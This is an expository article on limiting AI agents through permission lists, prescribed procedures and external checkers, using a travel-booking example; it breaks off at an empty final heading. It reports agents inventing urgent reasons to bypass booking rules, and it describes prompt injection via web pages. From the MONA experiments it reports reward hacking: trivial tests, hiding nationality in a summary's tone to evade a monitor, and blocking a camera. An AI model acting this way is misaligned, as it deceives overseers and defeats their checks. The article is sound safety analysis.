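# Restricting AI agents to declared data sources and procedures

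## Goals, prohibitions, permissions and procedures

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until the task is over. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle office tasks such as buying equipment or booking travel. Whoever sets up an agent has to decide how much of the work to specify in advance. One option is to state the desired result and let the agent decide how to reach it. Another, sometimes called structured agency, is to declare in advance which data sources the agent may read, which actions it may take and in what order, and then hold the agent to those rules.

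### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot look up a fare or pay for a ticket by itself. Developers make this possible by giving the model descriptions of *tools*, which are functions that ordinary software can run, and by wrapping the model in a program that runs them. This program is usually called the *harness*, a term listed in the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, which contains the tool's name and values for its arguments, such as `check_distance(origin="Toronto", destination="Chicago")`. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model reads all of the text again before it writes its next call.

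Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, write the loop down compactly. After $n$ steps the agent has a history

$$h = (o_0, \alpha_1, o_1, \alpha_2, o_2, \ldots, \alpha_n, o_n).$$

The first entry, $o_0$, is the task in plain language. After it come pairs: a tool call $\alpha_i$ and the result $o_i$ that came back from it. The agent is a function $\pi$ that turns a history into a probability distribution over possible tool calls. The next call is a draw from $\pi(\cdot \mid h)$. The loop ends when the agent draws a special call, `done`, or when the harness reaches some limit, such as a maximum number of steps. (Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, describes such limits as common.)

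Because $\pi$ gives probabilities, two runs of the same task can take different paths, so an agent that follows the rules in one run may break them in another. Because $\pi$ also takes in the whole history, anything in a tool result can change what the agent does next, whoever wrote it. The text that the model reads at each step, called its *context*, contains the deployer's instructions and the user's request alongside web pages, emails and database records. If someone writes on a hotel's web page that booking assistants should reserve the suite, the agent may treat that as an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

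What a tool call can do depends on its *credentials*, which are the passwords, keys and payment details sent with it. A model can write a flawless call to an airline's booking service, but the call will only book and pay for a flight if the company's login and card details are attached.

### Four ways to direct a travel-booking agent

Anand and colleagues use a small example that is handy for comparing ways of directing an agent. An employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The company's travel manual has three rules:

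- Check the distance before any booking.
- Book no flight for a trip under 500 km.
- Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left.

In this example, the distance check returns 700 km, so the agent may book a flight, but only in economy. A correct run can consist of just checking the distance, booking an economy seat and stopping.

Suppose the company ignores its manual and gives the agent an *open-ended goal*, which states the wanted result and leaves the means to the agent, such as "get this employee to Chicago by Tuesday." A business-class seat meets that goal as well as an economy seat does. An agent can also choose stranger means that meet a goal or only seem to. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example in which a user outside Japan asks an assistant to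 buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The mistake is plausible because the user had a nearby shop in mind but never wrote that down.

A *prohibition list* (or denylist) names forbidden actions and allows everything else. The company could forbid flights under 500 km and business class without an urgent reason. The agent could still book two flights in case one is cancelled, or email the employee's client to move the meeting, because nobody thought to forbid either. The rule about checking the distance is also hard to express as a prohibition, because it requires an action. The list can forbid booking before checking, but it can't require the check itself, since an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition.

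Under a *permission list* (or allowlist), the agent may do only what the list contains. For the Chicago trip, the list might contain a distance check, a seat search, a train booking and a flight booking. It might also name the company's fare database as a *declared source*, meaning one the agent may read for this task. The agent could then no longer email the client. IMDA, the Singapore authority behind the country's guidance on agents, suggests setting such limits at the planning stage by restricting an agent's access to tools and external systems. But the agent can still use permitted tools in a bad order. For example, it could book the flight before checking the distance, because both tools are on the list.

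A *procedure* states which steps a task requires, in what order and under what conditions. For example, a travel-booking agent first checks the distance. If it is under 500 km, the agent books a train. Otherwise, it books a train or an economy seat, taking business class only if economy is full and the request gives an urgent reason. It stops once a booking has gone through. Anand and colleagues point out that an agent could satisfy the distance rules alone by checking the distance and then quitting, so their version also requires it to complete the booking. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, Singapore's framework recommends that, for process-driven work, organisations write operating procedures that constrain the agent, instead of giving it the freedom to define every step.

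A procedure can leave some choices open. The travel manual doesn't specify which airline to use, or whether to take a train or a plane to Chicago. Companies can also combine goals, prohibitions, permissions and procedures. The manual contains a rule about order, a prohibition that depends on distance and a permission with two conditions, and the employee's request supplies the goal.

### Declaring a limit and enforcing it

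A company can declare what an agent reads, what it does and in what order, but getting one of these right doesn't guarantee the others. An agent that reads only the company's fare database can still book business class. An agent that has exactly the right tools and takes every step in the correct order can still read on an unreliable website that a 700 km trip is 450 km, and wrongly rule out the flight.

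There is also the matter of what makes a declaration count. The company can put it in the prompt and rely on the model to comply. Or it can translate the declaration into a machine-readable *policy* and install a *checker*, software outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed tool call under that policy. For the travel-booking agent the options look like this:

| Subject of the declaration | Telling the model | Enforcing it outside the model |
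|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | "Use only the company fare database." | The checker refuses queries to any other source. |
| What the agent does | "No business class without an urgent reason and a full economy cabin." | The checker refuses a business-class booking unless the record shows both. |
| In what order | "Check the distance first." | The checker refuses any booking on a route until a distance check for that route has run. |

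Telling the agent the rules takes much less work, since the manual already exists and someone only has to paste it in. But agents given the manual can still fail. When Anand and colleagues looked through the tool calls of agents in this travel setting, they often found attempts to book business class for an urgent reason that the agent had made up. Other runs never booked anything. A checker that accepted the agent's own claim of urgency would let the business-class bookings through, so their system extracts the facts from the employee's request before the agent makes its first call. The checker uses a formal version of the manual, which needs some logic explained later. A checker that only refuses calls also does not help when an agent never books anything.

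Shavit and colleagues distinguish three parties who can set limits on an agent: the model developer, who trains the model; the system deployer, who builds the product around it and connects the tools; and the user, who gives it a task. A developer can train a model to avoid certain actions, but the model's compliance is then probabilistic, like the rest of its behavior. A deployer can write the limits into code. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes such limits in its definition of an agent. Under this definition, a constraint structure records what the agent may perceive, do and change, and two components that involve no machine learning enforce those limits.

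### From fixed script to open-ended goal

These choices place a system on a range. A fixed script with no model is at one end. The employee fills in a web form, and code checks the distance and books the cheapest permitted seat. The script never skips a step, but it can't process an email that reads "same trip as last month, but I need to be back for my daughter's recital".

A *workflow* can handle that email. A program still fixes the path through the task, but it calls the model for particular steps, such as working out the dates from the message or judging whether a stated reason is urgent. Further along the range, the agent chooses each tool call itself and a checker refuses the ones that break the policy. At the far end, the agent has only a goal and a set of tools. Anthropic's main distinction falls in the middle of this range, between workflows, in which predefined code paths direct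 the model and the tools, and agents, in which the model directs its own process. It advised using workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. By that standard, a workflow seems suitable for booking a trip under a three-rule manual, but probably not for planning a two-week sales tour with six clients who keep changing their minds.

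### Autonomy as a design choice

It would be natural to assume that more capable models move along this range by themselves, and that limits are a stopgap for weak ones. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues against treating autonomy as an inevitable result of capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and it names five levels after the role that remains for the user:

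1. *Operator*: the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
2. *Collaborator*: both plan and work, and the user can take over at any point.
3. *Consultant*: the agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and feedback.
4. *Approver*: the agent comes to the user only when it gets stuck, needs credentials or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
5. *Observer*: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

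The essay then gives one agent the same research request at every level, keeping its model, tools and environment the same. At level 1 the agent suggests search queries while the user browses. At level 4 it interrupts for a login or to confirm the report's format, and at level 5 it delivers the report without asking. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the design. Even a system that can only call a calculator may run all day in the background unsupervised. With the same model, the travel-booking agent could pay for the ticket at once or wait for the employee's approval.

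This conceptual argument shows that autonomy can vary separately from capability, but not how far it does so in practice. Usage data give the argument some support. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve every action by default. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 did so in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect jumps if capability alone drove it. The trend is hard to interpret because the data come from one company's product while its user base was growing fast, but users clearly do change the approval setting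 themselves.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act, which depends on the agent's tools. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, broaden agency to include the information a system can access, and also grade it in five levels. At the lowest level, a model only reasons over text it is given. At the middle level, it has read-only access to outside sources, and at the top level it can take actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. In one of their examples, an agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It has a great deal of autonomy but cannot alter an official record. They also think the autonomy and agency scales constrain each other: the less often a person is present to catch mistakes, the less the agent should be able to do. They offer this as a qualitative sketch, without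 measurements, though the reasoning is hard to fault.

Neither scale covers procedures. A travel-booking agent that pays for tickets while a manager only watches the logs is at the top of both scales, whether or not it has to check the distance first. So a company can require a stricter order of steps without taking away a tool or adding an approval, which is a good part of the appeal of procedures.

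### What "structured agency" means

The term "structured agency" has no settled meaning. *On Building Reliable Agents*, one developer's self-described work in progress, uses it for a whole framework of constraints, external validation and composable tools. Definitions of "agent" also conflict. Shavit and colleagues characterise agentic systems as ones that pursue goals without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance, which makes structured agency sound close to a contradiction. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency defines an agent as software that pursues its goals "within assigned permissions and constraints", which makes "structured" nearly redundant.

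Here, structured agency means that people declare, before a task begins, which sources an agent may read, which actions it may take and, where it matters, the order of the steps, while a model still makes some of the decisions within those limits. The definition includes workflows, agents that choose their own steps under a checker, and agents given a manual in their prompt, even though only the model's own compliance enforces the manual. It excludes fixed scripts, which contain no model, and agents given only an open-ended goal and a request to be careful.

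## The case for prescribing procedures instead of goals, and the case against

An open-ended goal can take one sentence to write, while a procedure takes much longer and someone has to keep it up to date. Supporters of procedures mostly give three arguments for doing this work: stated goals leave out things that matter, large goals give an agent reasons to gather resources and resist correction, and people can judge a step before they know its results. Researchers developed these arguments for systems far more capable than a travel-booking agent, and some apply to simpler agents better than others do.

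### Stated goals leave things out

The argument from omission goes like this:

1. Anyone who states a goal leaves out some of what they care about.
2. An agent that searches hard for ways to meet the stated goal will sometimes find one that sacrifices what the statement left out.
3. A procedure confines the agent to steps that its author has considered.
4. Therefore, a procedure is safer than a goal wherever such a sacrifice would be costly.

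Leaving something out of a goal does little harm when nobody searches very hard for ways to meet it. A human assistant told to "keep travel costs down" won't book a 5 a.m. flight with two connections to save nine dollars. An agent scored only on cost might do so every time. In trained systems, researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes it to a mismatch between what designers intend and what they specify. Chess has an exact definition of winning. The video game StarCraft has a fairly good one, although people may silently assume a limit on how many actions a player takes per minute. For conversation or general computer use, it's hard to write any score that matches the intention, and stronger optimisers are more likely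 to find the mismatch.

The claim about procedures is the weakest part of the argument, because people who write procedures leave things out too. The travel manual doesn't mention arrival times, so an agent could obey all three rules and book a flight that lands after the meeting. But the worst that agent can do is book the worst train or plane seat the manual allows, while an agent with a goal and a company credit card can buy anything the card will pay for. This protection comes from the short list of permitted actions at least as much as from the order of the steps, so the argument supports permission lists about as well as it supports procedures.

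### Large goals and resistance to correction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that some means are useful for almost any end. It leads to a more alarming argument:

1. Money, information and continued operation help with a very wide range of goals.
2. An agent that has a large, long-lasting goal and plans well will recognise this.
3. Such an agent is more likely to reach its goal if nobody can change the goal or switch the agent off.
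4. Therefore, it has a reason to acquire resources and resist correction, almost whatever the goal is.

Few people dispute that money is useful, but gathering money or power would appeal only to an agent that compares plans by their results and has a goal big enough for extra power to help. The task "Get this employee to Chicago by Tuesday" ends on Tuesday, and control of the finance department would not help with it. But an agent with the goal "Keep our travel spending as low as possible for the next ten years" would do better if it could veto trips, and worse if a new manager decided that comfort also mattered.

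However, both of those instructions are goals. A deadline and a budget remove much of the reason to gather resources, even when no one prescribes any steps. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, similarly contrasts open-ended goals, which may motivate secret plans to gain power, with bounded tasks that have time and budget constraints. The argument therefore supports small tasks, and it supports procedures only to the extent that writing one makes a company break a large goal into small pieces.

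### Judging steps before the results are in

The remaining argument is about supervision:

1. The results of many important tasks arrive late, or are hard to judge even when they arrive.
2. People can often judge a proposed step before the agent takes it.
3. If every step is sound, the whole is sound.
4. Therefore, people can supervise such tasks better by judging steps than by judging results.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), from the non-profit research lab Ought, recommended building AI systems out of reasoning steps that people understand and supervising those steps directly, instead of training the whole system on its final results. This approach, usually called *process supervision*, appeals most for work like long-range forecasting, where the outcome may be years away. When an agent books a business trip, the confirmation email shows the result within a minute, but that is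 still too late to undo a mistake if the ticket is non-refundable.

But steps that each look sound can add up to something bad. Suppose an employee has an urgent reason to travel, and the manual rules out business class because one economy seat is left. The agent puts a temporary hold on that seat, checks the cabin, finds economy full and books business class. A reviewer who looked at each step separately might approve all of them. Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, which they define as an undesired strategy that scores well and has at least two steps that are jointly necessary for the score but insufficient alone. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself.

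### Proposals that replace the goal-seeking agent

Several researchers have used these arguments to propose alternatives to an AI that chooses its own means to a goal. The simplest is an AI that cannot act. *Tool AI*, a forum reference page, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who used it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. In Karnofsky's 2012 proposal, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with an explanation and some alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user. Similarly, a travel tool would rank the permitted fares and the employee would book one.

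But people still act on what a tool displays. A summary can leave out a drawback the person would have cared about, and people check less as they come to trust the tool. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, argues that if someone asks a tool AI for the best plan using the resources they control, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let the AI act.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of an AI that doesn't act. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would build theories to explain data and answer questions about them, with explicit uncertainty, and would have no goals of its own. They also suggest using it as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high.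 This resembles the checker for the travel manual, but that checker looks up whether a distance check has run, while a Scientist AI would have to predict consequences.

Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal still lets the agent act but changes how it chooses its actions. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh usually doesn't have to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings. The main attraction is that mistakes should be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur acts half-heartedly and somebody notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem.

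How Hugh rates actions still matters a great deal. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. To prevent this, Hugh has to make his ratings reflect how bad a collapse would be, or withhold a good rating from anyone who crosses without knowing that the bridge is safe, and either approach requires the ratings to specify some values.

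Drexler instead proposes dividing the work. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a collection of services for particular tasks, with no need for a single agent that does everything. In his later "open agency" model, generative models propose several plans, independent critics help people compare them, and agents with limited tasks, budgets and schedules carry out the chosen plan in increments. Other systems monitor the results. A large and very capable model could fill any of these roles. In his everyday example of travel planning, the bounded task is making the reservations, but he also thinks a single agent can be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks. The proposal is a sketch without experiments. Much depends on whether the critics are really independent, because two copies of one model will probably miss the same things.

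In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because risks to people rise as users give up control. One level below these on their scale is the multi-step agent, which decides which functions to use, when and how, from a set that people define. Under a prescribed procedure, people would make some of the decisions about which functions to use and most of the decisions about when to use them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues sort published claims about agents by the values at stake, such as safety and privacy, but do not measure how often agents at different levels cause harm. They also acknowledge that some benefits grow with autonomy. Their argument gives a reason to stop short of full autonomy but doesn't settle how much structure a less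 autonomous agent needs.

### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the argument about supervising steps. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high numerical rewards. Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), changes the rewards during training rather than enforcing a procedure on a finished agent.

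In ordinary reinforcement learning, training at step $i$ favours the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

Here $s_i$ is the current situation, $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. The sum is what makes the seat-hold trick pay. Holding the seat earns nothing at the time, but it gets credit for a later booking that scores well. MONA removes the sum and maximises

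$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to give this approval without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans this way, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer.

The paper supports this with a short proof about incentives. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can raise the total reward through its effects on later situations, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current situation and the current reward. By the same reasoning, training would not reward an agent for making itself harder to correct next week, but it could still reward the agent for misleading the overseer now.

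In each of three test environments, the researchers trained one agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, and gave both the same feedback on each step. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the coding environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated grader rewarded tests for being correct but ignored whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to exploit this omission. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. Across ten training runs per method, the ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on the training reward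 but lower on good tests that the researchers had held back.

The second environment involved loans. A model summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

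$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The ordinary agents beat that score, even though a monitor that penalised references to nationality found almost nothing. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, the ordinary agents' performance dropped sharply. The MONA agents stayed near the 0.4 limit, and the swap made no real difference.

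The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point per box, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from DeepMind's released data for agents with neural networks:

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
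|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These results weaken the case for the simplest form of process supervision. The ordinary agents received feedback on every step and still cheated, because they were also rewarded for results. Such training favours a process that looks good and produces a high score, so it can reward hidden tricks. MONA fails in a similar way if results influence the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model would make after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy's decision through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected decisions again.

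The experiments are artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. They told the coding model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and they built each environment to contain a tempting hack. In another environment, which they left out of the main results, they expected ordinary training to teach bidders to collude across a series of auctions. The bidders tried colluding but settled on competitive bidding. The experiments show that MONA can remove multi-step hacks when ordinary training produces them, but provide little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such hacks elsewhere.

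Heath, an independent researcher, reran the simpler, table-based version of Camera Dropbox. For the neural-network version, he checked DeepMind's stored results without repeating the full training, so the rates in the table are not an independent replication. In his new experiments, he replaced the DeepMind team's ideal approval, calculated from a known good strategy, with approval learned from examples. In the best run, the agent did not hack but did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. That run used 1,536 training steps, compared with around a million in the original work, and he ran most settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. It is still unclear whether MONA can be both safe and useful with an imperfect overseer.

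### Whether agents outcompete tools

The best-known objection to tool AI is that people won't stick with it. The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason is that people limit how fast the work can go. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for a fraction $h$ of the time a task takes, speeding up everything else can make the task at most $1/h$ times faster. If the person takes up half the time, the task can get at most twice as fast, however good the AI is. People may also stop adding anything. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, human players once improved on the computer's choices, but from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

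The technical reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

This argument has predicted demand well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, observes that developers are trying to make their models more agentic because customers want it. But the argument has less force against procedures than against tool AI. A travel-booking agent under a checker still acts, and no employee has to wait while code compares a distance with 500 km. Amdahl's law becomes a problem only where the procedure requires a person. If a manager takes an hour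 to approve a trip and the agent takes four minutes to do the rest, an infinitely fast agent would cut the total from 64 minutes to 60.

An agent can decide how long to compute without access to a payment card, but letting it choose what to read next conflicts with a list of declared sources. Restrictions on reading can make an agent less well informed. For example, one that can only query the fare database won't find out about a rail strike. The short proof establishes only what the *best* agent could do. An unrestricted agent could follow the travel manual perfectly, but the company worries that it won't.

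### Goals inside steps and aims inside models

A critic can also point out that procedures are full of goals, and that splitting a large goal into smaller ones doesn't make anyone better at stating them. The step "Find the cheapest economy seat that arrives before noon" describes a result but not how to achieve it. The agent might satisfy it with a fare that nobody can change or refund.

This is correct, and Farquhar and colleagues accept it for MONA. In their coding environment, an agent could still cheat in a single step by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. They reply that cheating within one step is usually easier to detect and prevent, and they therefore advise designers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. For the travel-booking agent, a step could be one search or one booking. They warn that a system with strongly superhuman abilities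 might need very short steps, and nobody knows how short.

Christiano considered a deeper version of the objection. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to think, and he may pursue accurate predictions as a goal. Christiano proposed making the thinking approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. The chain ends at simple instructions that a computer just executes. He wasn't sure this would work. In Arbital's version of the proposal, he wrote that the most important question to follow up is probably whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without internal goals.

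Training could also give a model aims that no procedure mentions. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that developers can't simply choose to build docile tools, because training that makes AIs more effective also makes them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 was pursuing a task that people had set, so the example shows that a model may find unexpected means to an assigned goal but doesn't show that it has aims of its own.

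MONA doesn't guarantee this either. It stops reinforcement learning from rewarding multi-step hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a "character" from other parts of its training may pursue hacks that reinforcement learning never encouraged. This is a strong reason to enforce procedures outside the model, because a checker that blocks business-class bookings will block them whatever the agent's motives are. But the checker can't stop an agent with bad motives from making harmful choices among the bookings the manual allows.

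### Results that need steps nobody foresaw

The most serious objection to procedures is that they rule out good surprises. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat expectations with Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have found such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They add that AlphaGo could safely surprise people because Go has a perfectly specified reward. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that people can't understand could be brilliant or could be exploiting a flaw in the reward.

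Supervising steps still allows some improvement on the supervisor. Suppose an expert would earn an expected total of $V_{\text{expert}}(s)$ from situation $s$, and approval measures how well the expert would do if they took over after the agent's next step. The MONA paper proves that a perfectly trained agent then satisfies

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\ge V_{\text{expert}}(s)$$

in every situation. The agent picks the best next step given how the expert would continue, and it does so again at every later step, so it does at least as well as the expert and sometimes better. The paper also proves that ideal approval leads to the best possible behaviour, but that takes an overseer who already knows the long-run value of every step, and such an overseer would hardly need the agent.

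Overseers can approve plans that they could not have written, since it is usually easier to recognise a good step than to think of one. Christiano similarly lets Hugh have hours, assistants and powerful computers, at least hypothetically, before he gives a rating. A procedure written in advance is more restrictive than either scheme, because its author has to think of every permitted step before the task begins. For trips to Chicago, this costs a company very little, since a clever route that the manual forbids might save forty dollars. But the only reason to use an agent that designs drugs might be that it can find steps nobody foresaw.

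## Permission lists compared with prohibition lists

A company that doesn't want to write a full procedure can instead list what an agent may or may not do. Suppose the travel-booking agent has twelve tools and the company wants it to use only four. A permission list with four entries and a prohibition list with eight set the same limits. If the airline's booking service later adds a thirteenth tool, which buys frequent-flyer points with the company's card, the agent can use it at once under the prohibition list but not under the permission list until someone adds an entry. The lists differ in their default, which is how they treat any action that nobody has listed.

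### Fail-safe defaults and least privilege

Security researchers recommended denying access by default long before there were AI agents to restrict. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) proposed eight design principles that security courses still teach (e.g. Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, bases access on permission instead of exclusion, so nobody has access until a rule grants it. The paper credits this principle to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965.

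The argument for this principle is mostly that designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the things they are protecting, and the resulting mistakes are easier to notice in a permission list. A mistake in a permission list tends to block someone who should have access, and that person soon complains. If the company forgets to permit train bookings, for example, the first employee who wants a train will report the problem. A mistake in a prohibition list tends to allow access that should be blocked, and normal use may never reveal it. The agent may buy paid seat upgrades for months before anyone in accounts notices that the company forgot to prohibit them. Portland State University's course page *Access Control and Authorization* describes allowlists as failing closed and denylists as failing open.

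The related principle of *least privilege* is that every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after misuse. A company that refuses everything by default and then permits four hundred tools has a fail-safe default but is still far from least privilege.

Saltzer and Schroeder treat refusal as the safe outcome. Refusal is usually safe when a program tries to read a file, but less so when an agent is halfway through a task. If an agent cancels an employee's Monday flight and the checker then refuses the Tuesday flight because the only seats left are on an unlisted airline, the employee has no flight. Refusal works best before the agent has changed anything, or when it can undo its changes.

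### Nearest unblocked strategies

If a prohibition list omits a harmful action, the omission does harm only when someone takes that action. An agent that searches for ways to meet a goal is more likely to find the action than someone who would only come across it by chance. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains that if an agent's best plan is $X$ and people forbid $X$, its next-best plan may be the most similar thing to $X$ that the ban doesn't cover.

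Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, so it considers how to invent a new one. Later it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign for voluntary use.

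In each round $i$, the AI maximises a utility function $U_i$ and finds a plan $X_i$ that people dislike. They add a penalty $P_i$ to get a new function,

$$U_{i+1}=U_i+P_i.$$

The AI then behaves acceptably until it becomes more capable. At that point, its best available plan $X_{i+1}$ closely resembles $X_i$, changed only enough to avoid the penalty. Similarly, if a company forbids business class, a travel-booking agent told to make trips as comfortable as possible could book premium economy. If the company forbids that too, the agent could book economy with extra legroom and a lounge pass.

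The problem arises only when the agent is searching for whatever best fits some criterion, people can't state exactly what they value, and there are too many similar options to list. In tic-tac-toe, people can check all nine squares and be sure that a ban on the centre misses no equivalent square. A choice among twelve tools with no free-text arguments is somewhat similar. A tool that sends emails is different, because nobody can list everything an email might cause.

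In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano agreed that maximising something while ruling out a few bad solutions looks doomed, but doubted that reasonable people would try to build such a system. His objection has some force for current agents, because a language model may well infer the purpose of the company's ban on business class and avoid the lounge pass too. But the company can't rely on this, since agents in the travel experiments invented urgent reasons to get around that ban.

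Yudkowsky concludes that AIs should work within approved categories of strategy rather than use any strategy that isn't banned. An agent with a permission list still looks for the best option among its permitted actions, and a combination of those actions can still cause harm. But people can examine four permitted tools much more thoroughly than everything an agent could buy with a company card.

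### Learning a permission list from examples

Designers can list an agent's tools by hand, but listing a robot's acceptable effects on a room is much harder. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way. Its designers could penalise breaking vases, then lamps, then laptops, but they would always miss something. *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), by Alex Turner writing as TurnTrout, proposed allowing a few effects and penalising all others.

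The method, *whitelist learning*, works as follows:

1. The agent divides its surroundings into objects and keeps a probability distribution over what each one is. For example, it might be 95% sure that an object is a vase.
2. It observes examples of acceptable changes and adds those changes to the whitelist.
3. When its actions shift probability from one kind of object to another, it receives a penalty proportional to the shift, unless the whitelist contains that change.

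The whitelist is directional, so it could permit turning shards into a vase without permitting the reverse. The penalty is added to the agent's ordinary reward, so the agent still has a reason to move the box.

Turner tested this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. He rewarded agents for reaching a goal square quickly and did not explicitly penalise them for breaking things. At what he considered reasonable levels of sensor noise, the whitelist agent completed every level without a side effect, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. The test was small, and it favoured the whitelist agent because the simulation supplied ready-made objects and mostly correct labels.

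Turner argued that an incomplete whitelist causes missed opportunities but not unsafe behaviour. Some of the problems he listed limit that claim. An agent could wipe a hard drive with a powerful magnet and receive no penalty, because the object would still be a hard drive. In the version he tested, sufficiently slow damage could also pass for sensor noise. The agents are also "clingy", meaning they try to stop other people from making unlisted changes. A possible adjustment would penalise a type of change only when it happens more often than it would without the agent.

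Office software has a problem similar to the hard-drive one. A checker that examines only tool names will permit a train booking whether the agent sends the railway the employee's name or their entire medical file, because refusing by default protects only against differences the checker can detect.

### When refusal is worth its cost

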